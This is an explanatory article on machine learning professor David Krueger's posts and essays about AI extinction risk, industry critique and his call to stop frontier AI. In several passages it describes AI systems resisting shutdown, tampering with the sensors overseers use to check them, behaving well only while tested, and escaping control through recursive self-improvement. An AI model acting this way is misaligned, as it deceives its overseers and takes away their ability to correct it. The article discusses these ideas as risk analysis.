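# David Krueger's posts on X about AI risk and the AI industry

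## Who David Krueger is and what his account contains

David Krueger is a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal and Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. He posts on X (formerly Twitter) as @DavidSKrueger, mostly about the possibility that AI will kill everyone and about the companies building it. Between 2022 and late 2026, his posts ranged from recommendations of technical papers to calls for governments to stop the development of more powerful AI. He argues for the same views at greater length in essays, forum posts, interviews and testimony, which often include reasoning that his posts leave out.

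### From deep learning to advocacy

Krueger went into AI research largely because he was worried about AI. In *Diary of a Doomer*, a memoir on the forum LessWrong, he writes that he knows of only one person who did so before him, Owain Evans, who later supervised his internship. As an undergraduate, Krueger took every AI-related course he could find and concluded that nobody in the field knew how to build a machine with human-like intelligence. In the summer of 2009, on a neuroscience programme in Houston, he heard a five-minute lecture on deep learning, which trains many-layered networks of simple artificial neurons on data. The lecturer ended with the conventional view that such networks did not work.

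Late in 2012, Krueger watched Geoffrey Hinton's online course. Hinton's team in Toronto had just won the leading image recognition contest with a neural network called AlexNet. Krueger was even more impressed by a network that produced text one character at a time. The text was mostly incoherent, but it included plausible made-up words. He had thought human-level AI was at least a century away, but now he thought it might be a couple of decades away.

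When Krueger began a master's degree in Montreal in 2013, he already knew the arguments that AI systems would seek power and resist being shut down. He recalled in *Facing AI extinction* (2023), a comment for New Scientist, that he had assumed researchers must have good reasons not to worry about these arguments. He expected either to learn those reasons or to find that researchers looked forward to AI replacing humanity or had not thought about the matter. Most had not thought about it, though some did look forward to AI replacing humanity. When a labmate asked over drinks what would happen after superhuman AI, Krueger answered that it would "eat the earth", meaning that it would turn the planet's matter into something more useful to itself. He says the others at the table looked at him as if he were crazy.

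The argument moved to email after Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. Yoshua Bengio, one of Krueger's supervisors, played down the danger on Radio-Canada and sent the recording to the research group's mailing list, along with an article criticising an open letter on AI from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. Krueger replied that he agreed more with the alarmists. He wanted research to be radically refocused on the risks, and he thought political change mattered even more, because competing countries and companies would take the immediate benefits of more powerful AI and discount the long-term danger. The thread had 66 replies, including 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. Bengio has since become a leading advocate for addressing these risks.

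Most of *Diary of a Doomer* is Krueger's memory of arguments he thinks he won, so it is weaker evidence than the email, which he reprints at length. The email contains the main elements of his later posts: alarm about extinction, impatience with measured language, and a belief that competition is the root of the problem.

He stayed in Montreal for a doctorate, during which he interned on DeepMind's safety team in 2018. In 2021 he became an assistant professor at Cambridge, where he led a group working on deep learning and AI safety. According to *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia and Coordination*, the written introduction to a podcast interview, he had no research agenda of his own for the group and let his seven PhD students direct their own work. In *David Krueger*, a Future of Life Institute profile from the same period, he called AI risk an unprecedented problem of global coordination,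 in which technical research was unlikely to be decisive.

In 2023 he was a research director on the founding team of the British government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. Mattila writes in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab* that he spent six months there and left in early 2024, but Krueger's CV lists the position as September to December 2023. Also in 2023, he initiated a public statement on extinction risk that Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of other researchers signed.

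Krueger moved back to Montreal in 2024, and the Canadian research organisation CIFAR appointed him to an AI chair in 2025. CIFAR's biography, *David Krueger*, describes his work as reducing the risk of human extinction through technical research and "education, outreach, governance and advocacy". Mila's *David Scott Krueger* has the same wording, so two academic institutions present his campaigning as part of his work. He has taken leave from the university for 2026 to run Evitable, a nonprofit he founded to oppose the race to superintelligence. He also writes a newsletter.

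### The terms, and his own estimate

*Extinction risk*, or x-risk, is the chance that AI leads to the death of all humans. Many writers use x-risk more broadly, for any permanent loss of humanity's future, even if people survive but have no say in how the world is run. Krueger usually means literal extinction.

He thinks it could happen suddenly, through a takeover by a "rogue" system that no longer obeys anyone, or more gradually. Krueger told the ethics committee of Canada's House of Commons that even if companies kept control of their systems at first, people should expect AI to replace them throughout society, in political decisions as well as in jobs, because the systems would decide too fast for humans to participate meaningfully. In both cases the danger comes from *superintelligence*, which he described to the committee as AI that is much smarter than people in every area and can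 do anything a human can do on its own. He estimated that it was about five years away if nobody intervenes.

A person's *p(doom)* is their estimate of the probability that AI leads to catastrophe for humanity. The estimate is a judgement, since there are no past cases to check it against, and people who give one do not always mean the same catastrophe. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that researchers' figures were commonly 10% or 20% and sometimes far higher.

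Krueger's estimate of extinction risk is at the high end. In *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, a written answer to a survey about resilience, Krueger (2026) wrote that extinction was not guaranteed but "could be more likely than not". Mattila attributes the same phrase to him, with the condition that governments do not change course. Given that condition, someone who expected governments to act in time could accept Krueger's estimate and still put the overall chance of extinction well below half. The estimate is also less precise than a percentage, since "more likely than not" covers anything above 50% and "could be" makes the claim more tentative.

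*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Krueger worked on alignment for years, and in his Future of Life Institute profile he rated reward modelling, in which a system learns from human judgements what it should aim for, among the most promising approaches in the short term. His later testimony to the Canadian committee was much bleaker. He said that researchers know how to instil goals in AI systems only approximately, and that even a small error might lead a superintelligent system to take the resources people need to survive. This argument depends mainly on the claim that a small error could be lethal, which he asserted without defending in a short opening statement.

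Krueger is not satisfied with the usual fallbacks of studying how AI systems work inside and testing them for safety. He said that developers grow these systems by training them on data and do not understand how the resulting systems work inside, a problem nobody has solved despite thousands of papers. Existing safety tests can show that a system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe. His earlier and later statements are compatible, since an approach can be the best available and still fall far short. He no longer expects more research money to close the gap in the foreseeable future.

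A *pause* is a halt to the development or release of more capable AI, whether by company decision, law or treaty. The word covers anything from a few months' delay by one company to a worldwide ban, and Krueger wants something close to a worldwide ban. He asked for "an immediate, indefinite international moratorium on frontier AI development" in *Human extinction 'just a matter of time'* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026). Frontier AI means the most capable systems of the day. In a footnote to his LessWrong post *Stop AI*, he explains that by stopping AI he means an indefinite global pause, so he uses "pause" and "stop" for much the same policy.

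In *What happens after we stop AI*, Krueger says he is more interested in using a pause for social reforms than for safety research, though most people he talks to want to know how much safety research could be done. The reforms include a ban on using AI to impersonate people and payment for those whose data AI companies use. He is not much concerned with how a pause might end, unless uncertainty about it prevents the pause from happening.

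### The account

X was already Krueger's main outlet during his Cambridge years. On his old LessWrong profile, he wrote that he was "more active on Twitter" than on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, its sister site for technical work. The profile is undated but lists him as an assistant professor at Cambridge, which places it between 2021 and 2024. His newer profile still lists his X account first, above his website and newsletter. In 2026 he was writing a blog post a day, spending an hour or two on each, and many of them also appeared on LessWrong.

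Krueger's display name on X includes the pause, stop and rewind symbols from a media player. The first two match what he asks for in *Stop AI*, and the third probably stands for undoing some of what the industry has already built. He told the Canadian committee that one simple way to prevent superintelligence would be to get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. He thought this was feasible because the supply chain has so few companies, and he acknowledged that there might be cheaper methods. A commenter under *Stop AI* thought that dismantling the supply chain by international agreement was nearly impossible, and feared that success would do enough damage to end technological progress. The commenter preferred Krueger's "stop" to other campaigners' "pause", and accused those campaigners of choosing the milder word to make their real position palatable.

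Many of the posts survive only as copies on other pages, so the record is partial and leans towards posts that somebody noticed. Upcarta, a site that collects people's recommendations, has two from late 2022. One recommends a ten-page summary of the alignment problem, partly because it explains why researchers "don't think it's crazy to talk about AI killing everyone". The other opens with "Another post by", which suggests that it continued a thread whose beginning is missing. An aggregator's headline is somebody else's summary, so only the text of a post is good evidence of what Krueger wrote.

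## 2022 to 2024: urging researchers to speak and answering sceptics

On 23 October 2022, in a post that opens with "Another post by", Krueger recommended a reply by Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein to Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). Grace had published her piece two months earlier, listing the gaps she saw in every step of the basic case for extinction risk. That case is roughly that superhuman AI systems would probably pursue goals, that those goals would probably be bad for people, and that systems that capable would probably get their way.

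Grace's first objection was that a system could be useful and commercially competitive without looking for strange ways to reach its objective. Jenner and Treutlein answered that this depends on how hard the objective is. A system can drive a car across town without doing anything strange, but one that reliably does what all of humanity cannot, such as preventing every disease, has to find methods nobody has thought of, and many of those involve acquiring resources or manipulating people.

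She also suggested that small errors in an AI's values might be harmless. Jenner and Treutlein agreed when the errors are small everywhere. If the score a system maximises never differs from the true value of a state of the world by more than a small amount ε, the state with the highest score is at most 2ε worse than the best one available. But they expected the score to be nearly right in ordinary situations and wildly wrong in a few. Their example was a system that tampers with the sensors people use to check on it, so that everything looks fine and earns a high score.

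Grace's last doubt was that a system slightly smarter than a person might not be able to overpower humanity, just as corporations have not. Jenner and Treutlein replied that developers will keep building more capable systems until one can. A commenter objected that the capability needed will rise, because people will get better at controlling AI and may use some systems to keep others in check. Jenner and Treutlein's argument depends on trial and error failing before AI can take over alignment research. They thought that quite likely, but acknowledged that reasonable people might disagree.

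Krueger (2022) called this "a great response". Grace had mostly made him more optimistic about a slow take-off, in which AI grows more capable over years instead of suddenly, but much of his remaining pessimism came from "general pessimism about advanced info-tech + society". A comment under the reply is very probably his too, since it makes the same point about Grace and slow take-off. The commenter feared that AI would strengthen corporations with bad objectives, and that developers would release systems even when nobody could tell whether they were aligned.

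This position is harder to refute with technical arguments, since society could handle AI systems badly even if Grace is right about how they will behave. It is also further from showing that AI would cause extinction. Information technology can do a great deal of social damage without killing everyone, and a short post leaves out the steps from that damage to extinction.

### Achiam and the size of the estimates

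Three weeks later Krueger answered a 28-part thread by Joshua Achiam, a safety researcher who later became OpenAI's head of mission alignment. Achiam (2022) expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, within two decades. He thought extinction risk was real but that people greatly exaggerated the chance of an AGI killing everyone as a means to some other end. He argued that an AGI that wanted to avoid being shut down could make people so happy that they wanted to keep it running. He also expected bottlenecks to prevent a system from becoming superintelligent in many fields within a week of starting to improve itself.

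He also criticised the field's culture. He thought anxiety and wild speculation had inflated AI safety researchers' estimates, and that these researchers treated anyone with a low estimate as disloyal or unserious. In his view, people who could have argued back had no time to write the long, jargon-heavy papers the community expected. He believed outsiders noticed the bad reasoning and discounted the whole field, which made the real risks harder to address.

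Krueger replied on 13 November that the thread made "a lot of good points" which many people in AI safety seemed to underappreciate. He also said he had "several significant disagreements", but the surviving copy of his reply cuts off before the first one. Krueger's October post gives some idea of how their views compared. Achiam's argument about a friendly AGI concerns a machine that might kill on purpose, and it does little to rule out a gradual loss of control through companies and institutions, which was closer to Krueger's worry. Achiam shared some of that worry. He feared that the world would become stranger and harder to understand as AI systems ran more of it in ways nobody could explain.

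Krueger and Achiam were much further apart on probabilities. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis*, Achiam put the chance of everyone being dead by 2032 at about one in a million, and held that people who gave 5% or more to an immediate, intentional killing of everyone were not thinking clearly. Krueger's "could be more likely than not" covers any route to extinction and has no date attached, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it. Mowshowitz objected that Achiam's approach adds up the disasters one can describe and counts everything else as safe. Mowshowitz, a pessimist, thinks good outcomes have to be engineered, so he does not assume that the remaining futures are safe.

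### Why researchers kept quiet

Five months after Achiam blamed culture for the high estimates, Krueger blamed it for the low ones. New Scientist published his article *Facing AI extinction* online on 19 April 2023 under the title *Why do some AI researchers dismiss the potential risks to humanity?* It opens with the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, laughing at a question about whether it was crazy to worry that AI would kill everyone on Earth, which Krueger said it was not.

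Krueger traced his colleagues' attitude to the field's history. By 2012 several waves of hype had come to nothing, and most AI researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence. They worked on narrower problems such as self-driving cars. When people outside the field raised the question again, researchers assumed they were ignorant and dismissed their worries as science fiction. In Krueger's experience, the researchers themselves often did not know the arguments.

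He told them briefly that humans' cognitive abilities let them outcompete other species for resources and drive many of them extinct, and that AI could do the same to humans. More concretely, he said it could displace people economically, and politically by manipulating them.

Krueger answered the objection that AI is a tool, and that its users would therefore stay in charge, by saying that many people might deploy a system with a 99% chance of making them phenomenally rich and powerful, even if it had a 1% chance of escaping their control and killing everyone. Whoever deployed it would keep the whole gain, while everyone alive would share the risk. If 69 people each took such a gamble independently, humanity's chance of surviving all of them would be about one half (0.99^69).

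Krueger later gave a harsher account to the Canadian parliamentary committee, testifying that extinction risk had been a taboo subject for most of his time in the field and that researchers "feared for their careers if they talked about it". He said this had delayed the public debate by years.

The article and the testimony describe different problems. Researchers who have never met the arguments need someone to explain them, while those who are already worried need some protection if they speak. Both kinds no doubt existed, but the evidence for the taboo is mostly testimony from people who were campaigning on the issue. Krueger's own career doesn't fit the taboo well, since by his account he raised the subject at every opportunity for more than a decade, and Cambridge hired him anyway. Achiam's complaint that sceptics were punished doesn't contradict Krueger, because the AI safety community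 was a small group inside a much larger field. Someone could lose standing in that community for giving a low estimate of the risk, and in the wider field for giving a high one.

### One sentence, many names

On 30 May 2023 the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Krueger told the committee that he had initiated the statement, and he repeated this on LessWrong while raising money for Evitable. Both times he mentioned it only briefly and did not describe what he had done. *AI Safety Newsletter #9*, published by the Center, credits the Center with writing the statement, though the idea could still have been his. Krueger is on the Center's list of signatories.

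The design suited people who were worried but silent. The preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* says that it can be difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that one aim is to create "common knowledge" of how many experts share them. Common knowledge means that everyone knows others are worried, and knows that the others know it too. Signing with hundreds of colleagues also carries much less personal risk than speaking alone.

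The statement's brevity also helped. In *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023), Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, said the 22 words were meant to unite experts who disagreed about the dangers and remedies, and that a long list of policies would have diluted the message. The organisers first showed the sentence to a few prominent experts, including Hinton, before it reached the major AI companies. More than 350 people signed, among them the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. An open letter in March calling for a six-month pause had collected over 1,000 signatures, but few from the leading companies. Hendrycks called the new statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their fears only in private.

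However, Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta and had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, had not signed. Neither had Meta's leaders, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

The one-sentence statement got a great deal of attention. CNN and the New York Times led with extinction, and Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said the government was looking at the matter very carefully. Mowshowitz noted in his newsletter *AI #14* that this time nobody laughed when a reporter raised the statement at the White House.

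The statement is good evidence that prominent researchers took extinction seriously, but such a short text is almost no evidence for Krueger's own estimate. One reader quoted by Mowshowitz pointed out that halving a small risk still mitigates it. Another thought the wording could be only as strong as the least worried important signatory would accept. Someone with Achiam's views could have signed without contradiction.

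### Distraction, hype and the missing mechanism

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, suspected the companies' motives. In tweets quoted in PC Gamer's *AI industry begs someone to please stop the AI industry*, he argued that a far-fetched scenario draws attention away from AI's effects on labour, privacy and the environment. Those effects are expensive to address, he said, while protecting against a machine "waking up" is not. He also thought the warning was a way to make the products sound powerful, when they only used human training data to guess words, pixels or sounds. He accepted that many signatories were sincere. The linguist Emily Bender called the list "a wall of shame".

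Haydn Belfield replied that Calo's theory did not fit the signatories. By his count, more than 250 were university professors, who had no products to hype or business models to protect. That is a good answer for Krueger and most of the others, but not for the company heads, who signed and kept building AI. Calo's remark about guessing words is also weaker than it sounds, because we cannot tell how capable a system can become from the way it learns.

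The Center answered the charge of distraction by saying that present and future harms share some remedies, such as making developers legally liable for what their systems do. The summary above the online version of Krueger's article had made a similar point in April, saying that extinction risk was more speculative than problems such as bias but that "the basic solution is the same". The overlap is limited, because liability can deter a company from copyright infringement but is a poor deterrent to extinction, after which nobody would be left to sue. No direct reply from Krueger to Calo has turned up.

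Nello Cristianini, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Bath, objected that the statement named no mechanism by which AI would cause extinction. He was right, but the statement had to leave this out to get so many people to sign. Krueger does not seem to have answered him directly either. A month earlier, his New Scientist article had partly described a mechanism, citing competition for resources, economic and political displacement, and people willing to gamble with everyone's lives. The last of these is the most convincing, because it requires only ordinary greed. The comparison with other species shows that a more intelligent competitor can be deadly, but it does not explain how AI systems would come to compete with people.

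### Why a technical fix would not be enough

Krueger (2023) developed his pessimism about society into a fuller argument in *Sociotechnical AI safety*, a short talk to other safety researchers on 9 December. He gave two reasons why safety is not purely a technical problem: it is expensive, and it is a common good. A developer who makes a system safer pays the whole cost, while everyone shares the benefit of not going extinct, so developers invest too little in safety.

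His main example was keeping a human in the loop, which means having people review a system's work before it continues. An organisation may take weeks to discuss results and choose its next step, while an AI system takes milliseconds. Krueger used this difference to answer a common argument against pausing, that computer chips would pile up during a pause and AI would leap ahead when it ended. He thought taking humans out of the loop would cause a much bigger leap. His comparison shows how tempting it will be to stop supervising AI, but the stockpiled chips would still be a risk, and a badly managed pause could end with both leaps at once.

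Krueger also did not think that solving alignment would be enough. He asked the audience to imagine everyone waking up a thousand times smarter. People would start exploiting flaws in laws and norms that they are not clever enough to exploit now, and the result might look like anarchy. If Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, were the only person to wake up a million times smarter, the result would be an extreme concentration of power. The first case stands for AI that obeys its users and the second for AI that obeys its developer. Krueger conceded that norms might adapt if the change came smoothly enough.

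Krueger thought partial success at alignment could even make things worse, and called this the "ditch of danger". People have little reason to deploy a badly aligned system, because it does not do what they want. As alignment improves, the system becomes useful before it becomes trustworthy, so there is pressure to deploy it too early. He imagined making a billion dollars from a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. With eight billion people alive, that gamble would kill 8,000 people on average, but the person taking it would have only a one-in-a-million chance of dying from it.

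Krueger said he wanted to think he would refuse, but that if such systems existed, everyone would probably die very quickly. His numbers do not support that, because it would take nearly 700,000 one-in-a-million gambles to bring the chance of survival down to a half, compared with 69 at the 1% risk in his article. The argument works if people will accept much larger risks, or if there are extremely many deployments.

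He expected there to be many of them. He pictured a future "primordial soup" in which people plug AI into everything, much as they now connect software they do not understand to other people's software that they cannot see. Such combinations might overcome language models' weaknesses, including their trouble with planning, without anyone having designed them to.

Krueger wanted more technical research that would support governance. In his largest concession to Calo's side, he told the audience that AI ethics researchers had relevant expertise and that, as far as he could tell, nobody in the safety community really understood their work. He was not hopeful about the timing, since scientists had agreed about climate change for roughly 40 years without the world solving it, and they did not yet agree about AI safety at all. He concluded that people might have to "forgo AI to a significant extent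 for a long time" and should start preparing for that now.

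## 2025 to July 2026: criticism of AI companies and the call to stop

At the end of 2023, Krueger told other researchers to start preparing for a world with much less AI, and two years later he was trying to organise the public to demand one. He announced his newsletter, The Real AI, on LessWrong on 20 September 2025. By "real AI" he means future systems as smart as people, rather than today's chatbots. On 7 November he posted on LessWrong that his new nonprofit, Evitable, was hiring. Later that day he shared a newsletter essay called *AI is not inevitable*, which is also the idea behind the nonprofit's name.

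In a fundraising comment on LessWrong, Krueger wrote that Evitable exists to "inform and organize the public" about AI's risks to society and to end the race to superintelligence. He hopes that in ten years people will see that race much as they now see slavery. Such a change in attitudes is a more ambitious goal than a new law, which the next government could repeal. The timeline is also optimistic. According to the summary of his interview on the podcast For Humanity, he believes there are less than five years to change course, so the campaign would have to succeed well before the ten years are up.

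### The march in San Francisco

On 21 March 2026 Krueger took part in Stop the AI Race, a march on the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Its organiser, Michaël Trazzi, expected about 140 people (*Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, 2026). The marchers wanted each chief executive to say whether they would stop developing new frontier models if every other major lab credibly did the same. Trazzi said the march came after Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause development from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company will have in place as its models grow more capable.

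Two weeks later, Krueger wrote about the day in a newsletter essay, *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*. He mentioned about fifty marchers who celebrated with him in a park afterwards and about a hundred others. In a footnote, he limited the title's claim to protests specifically about AI safety, and supposed that opposition to AI or to data centres on other grounds had drawn larger crowds. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* put attendance at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred, "mostly men, very earnest, and nearly all white".

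Krueger's speech was about refusing to accept the unacceptable and "the lie of AI inevitability". He had written it out beforehand, which he could remember doing only twice before. He also wanted the chief executives to do more than answer Trazzi's yes-or-no question. He thought they should be shouting that AI was moving too fast and that they wanted to stop.

Nearly everyone who came to the march seemed to know someone else who was coming, and flyers had done little to bring people in. Krueger compared recruiting marchers to filling a bar for a friend's band. He noticed that far more people were in the park than in the march, and wondered how to get the millions of Americans who worry about the speed of AI to march too.

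Transformer thought the demand was part of the problem, because a hedged request about what companies would do if all the others did it too can rally only so many people. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told the outlet that the protests that matter will be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. But the commentator Anton Leicht feared that a movement that took up everybody's complaints would drop the issue of extinction. Krueger claimed only that the march's message was already appealing enough to bring in many more people, not that it was the best one for most people. The turnout doesn't test his claim, because the crowd was made up of friends and friends of friends. The organisers held another Stop the AI Race march in San Francisco on 11 July, shown in a photograph in *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026).

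Krueger was also looking for political allies, and in April wrote about appearing on a panel with the left-wing American senator Bernie Sanders and about the political feasibility of stopping AI.

### What companies mean by "aligned"

Most of Krueger's detailed criticism of the companies is in his newsletter. Two of his essays from April 2026 are about the words "safety" and "alignment". He had distinguished between the two since at least February 2023, when he wrote on LessWrong that alignment was not the same as preventing extinction.

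In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, Krueger writes that people worried about extinction began to speak of "AI safety" around 2015, a term broad enough to include stopping self-driving cars from crashing. Krueger sees this as an effort to make their subject respectable. It worked well enough that the other research director at the British institute he helped found called himself a safety researcher but not an *existential* safety researcher. People adopted "alignment" for the narrower problem of stopping a superintelligent system from pursuing goals of its own, and that word has since become the respectable one. A researcher recently told Krueger that he did alignment, "not that crazy safety stuff", and Krueger remarked that five years earlier the researcher might have said the opposite.

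Krueger's second essay, *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, explains how this happened. GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT, was trained only to predict the next word of text from the internet, and it did not follow instructions. A clever user could still get it to translate by typing a list of English fruits with their French names and leaving the last French name blank. The model already had the ability, and alignment techniques taught it to respond to a plain request. Many researchers then used "alignment" to mean getting language models to do what people want. The original alignment problem was to build a system so trustworthy that people could safely put it in charge of things.

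Krueger's main objection is that developers usually claim their systems are aligned without proving it. He calls this the *assurance problem*. Even if developers had aligned a system, they would have no clear way to know. They train a system by rewarding some behaviour and discouraging other behaviour, rather than by writing goals into it. Krueger compares this to training a dog with treats, and good behaviour in training is weak evidence of a system's goals. When a company describes its model as aligned, he takes this to mean that it seems aligned to the people who work there. He thinks developers are unwilling, and probably unable, to justify the claim properly.

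He also distinguishes *intent alignment*, where a system behaves as its user intends, from *value alignment*, where it acts on the user's values without being told what to do. A translation app needs only intent alignment, but an agent that predicts what its owner would want next and does it without being asked needs something much closer to value alignment, because the owner may not regain control if the agent's values are slightly off. Krueger expects such agents to become popular before anyone can show that they are trustworthy, because agents that wait for instructions are slower.

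Even a perfectly aligned AI system would be aligned with some person or institution. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper Krueger co-wrote, argues that AI systems might end up serving institutions such as companies, which care about profit and not fundamentally about people. His essay also warns of a sudden coup by people who control the systems.

Krueger concludes that all these confusions make the situation look better than it is. Most of them do, but using "aligned" broadly can also make things look worse. If "aligned" means doing what the user wants, a chatbot that ignores a request for a short answer is misaligned, even though the failure is harmless. The assurance problem is his best point because it holds however well-behaved a model appears.

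Some critics of the AI industry use the word "safety-washing", by analogy with greenwashing, for presenting a company or product as safer than its conduct warrants. Krueger does not use the word in either essay. A commenter on *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people working in the AGI industry* dismisses safety jobs at the leading companies as "performative safety-washing and PR" and calls the people who hold them traitors to the species. Krueger's essays discuss what is needed to support a claim of safety, and his argument would apply equally to a company that sincerely believed its own claims.

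### Incentives as an excuse

In an essay of 4 April 2026, *"Following the incentives"*, Krueger criticised the defence that competition leaves AI companies no choice. The complaint was an old one on LessWrong, whose *Incentives* index lists both his essay and Tal Yarkoni's *No, it's not The Incentives—it's you*, which a user shared there in 2019. Yarkoni's piece drew 119 comments on the forum, compared with four for Krueger's.

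In a 2023 talk, Krueger himself blamed incentives for developers' weak investment in safety. The two positions are consistent, because an incentive can explain what somebody does without making it acceptable.

He made a similar point in a radio interview in about June 2026, when the host asked about Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, which alleges that the company knowingly released an unsafe product that contributed to at least one suicide. Chicago's Morning Answer's *David Krueger on AI* summarises his analogy: everyone would hold a company responsible if its call-centre staff sometimes encouraged people who wanted to hurt others. The company could hardly defend itself by saying that its rivals trained their staff no better. According to Krueger, AI developers know that users can reliably get around their guardrails.

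Competition is a stronger excuse for not stopping altogether, because a company that stops alone loses its business while the others carry on, perhaps with less care. The marchers in San Francisco therefore asked only for a conditional promise, and so did Krueger, whose imagined statement for the chief executives ended, "If governments can solve the coordination problem we are SO THERE!" A company can say that without losing customers, so competition is a much weaker excuse for staying silent than for not stopping.

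### Was the RSP a promise?

Promises are worth less if a company can withdraw them when they become hard to keep. Krueger argued in a LessWrong comment that Anthropic had done something like this with its RSP. The comment was about an update to the policy, very probably the one that had prompted the march.

Krueger was replying to someone who probably worked at Anthropic, since they had written "our RSP". This person had named a condition that Anthropic would meet by committing a severe or wilful violation of the policy, or by misleading the public about it. Krueger tried to show that Anthropic had already met it.

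Krueger guessed that most readers had taken Anthropic's RSP, or at least its pledge to hold back dangerous models, as a "COMMITMENT". They thought it meant "we won't do this", rather than that Anthropic wouldn't do it unless it first publicly changed its mind. Many people in the AI safety community had been confused about this, and Krueger argued that Anthropic could easily have corrected them, and that by failing to do so it had let a significant part of the public be misled.

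If those readers were right and the RSP had been a firm commitment all along, then Anthropic had broken an implied promise to keep honouring it. Krueger thought the other person then had to agree that the condition was met, argue that the public had clearly understood the policy to be revisable, or deny that any implied promise existed. He asked which it was, and no answer has been found.

Anthropic would naturally take the second option. Companies often revise their policies, and readers who knew that had no reason to treat this one as permanent. Krueger acknowledged that good data on what people had believed would be hard to get, so this part of his argument rests on a guess. But a policy meant to restrain a company under competitive pressure does very little if the company can rewrite it under that pressure, so readers who assumed that Anthropic wanted the policy to work would have expected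 it to be hard to change. Even if nobody was misled, the episode supports Krueger's wider view that voluntary commitments cannot replace law.

### Getting rid of the chips

In his January 2026 survey answer, Krueger called an international ban on developing more powerful AI the main thing to do, and said other measures might reduce the risk but not to an acceptable level. *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, from the start of April, described how such a ban could work. Krueger was responding to the documentary *The AI Doc*, which he liked except for its discussion of solutions. He thought the film offered a choice between government surveillance of everybody and powerful AI in the hands of terrorists.

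Krueger says he used to think those were the only choices. In 2023 he realised that, because progress in AI depends on enormous spending on hardware, governments could get rid of the hardware. He calls this hardware "compute", meaning advanced AI chips and the factories that make them.

Very few companies can make these chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes the most advanced ones, with Samsung and Intel perhaps a few years behind and China's SMIC further back. TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and ASML depends on lenses from Zeiss in Germany. Most of the high-quality silicon comes from one mining district in North Carolina. The finished chips mostly go to data centres, which need so much power and cooling that they are hard to hide. Nearly all of the important parts of the supply chain are in the United States or in places friendly to it.

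Krueger proposes that countries agree to shut this system down and check that the others are complying. Governments would compensate the companies and buy back unaccounted-for chips, perhaps for well above their price. They might also have to monitor former industry workers in case any secretly resumed their work, but he says this would fall far short of mass surveillance. He regards the United States as the main obstacle because it is furthest ahead and racing hardest.

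He argues that governments should act soon because the method gets weaker every year. As chip-making knowledge spreads, old chips pile up and models become more capable, smaller amounts of hidden computing power could be dangerous. If governments wait, he expects either a slow drift into mass surveillance or a disaster followed by panic, in which countries bomb data centres and risk a world war.

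One reader asked whether Krueger wanted to close TSMC entirely. Krueger had said that consumers would mainly be giving up AI, since phones and laptops have barely improved in recent years. The reader took this to mean that factories would keep making phones and laptops, but thought that closing the silicon mines seemed to mean an end to everything made with high-quality silicon. Krueger's essay is unclear on this. He writes in one place of getting rid of the factories and in another of shutting down "much of the operations" of the leading hardware companies. A factory allowed to make older chips could probably go back to making newer ones, so every exemption makes the ban easier to break.

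On LessWrong, one commenter on Krueger's essay asked whether he approved of the bombing of data centres in a war then under way, and whether he would want it to spread. The essay more or less answers this, since it lists bombed data centres among the outcomes he wants to prevent. Another commenter agreed with Krueger and said that every question about how to stop comes down to "actually wanting to". Krueger similarly writes that closing the factories would be easy enough if governments wanted to. The narrow supply chain is a good reason to think a ban is physically possible, but it is much weaker evidence that countries which expect to gain wealth and military power from AI would agree to one.

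### AI that builds AI

Krueger also objects to *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. In the radio interview, he was most focused on people using AI to cause mass casualties, for instance with new biological weapons, and raised recursive self-improvement as a longer-term risk. He described companies using AI to improve AI, then using the smarter result to improve it again, with people doing less and less of the work until the process runs by itself. He said many researchers expect this to take AI systems from roughly their present level to far beyond human ability in weeks or months. He called it incredibly dangerous and said companies are doing it even though no one should.

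Krueger gives another reason in his April essay on alignment. If each generation of AI designs the next, the final system might work completely differently from anything people have studied. Techniques for aligning today's models, or for checking whether the alignment worked, might then be useless. A sufficiently clever system might also behave well only while people were testing it.

The forecast of weeks or months is the most disputable part. Experiments and chip production take time, and in 2022 Achiam had expected bottlenecks to prevent a takeoff within a week. But the objection does not depend on that speed. If the process took five years and people stopped understanding the designs after the first year, they would still end up relying on systems they could not check.

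*Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported on 5 June that Anthropic wanted AI labs, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began building their own successors. Krueger wants companies to stop before that point. In September, he thought an industry slowdown plan did not go far enough, Vennavally-Rao reported. Waiting for the danger to appear relies on people noticing in time and on companies still being willing to slow down when their models are improving fastest.

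### Fable, and the case against a pause

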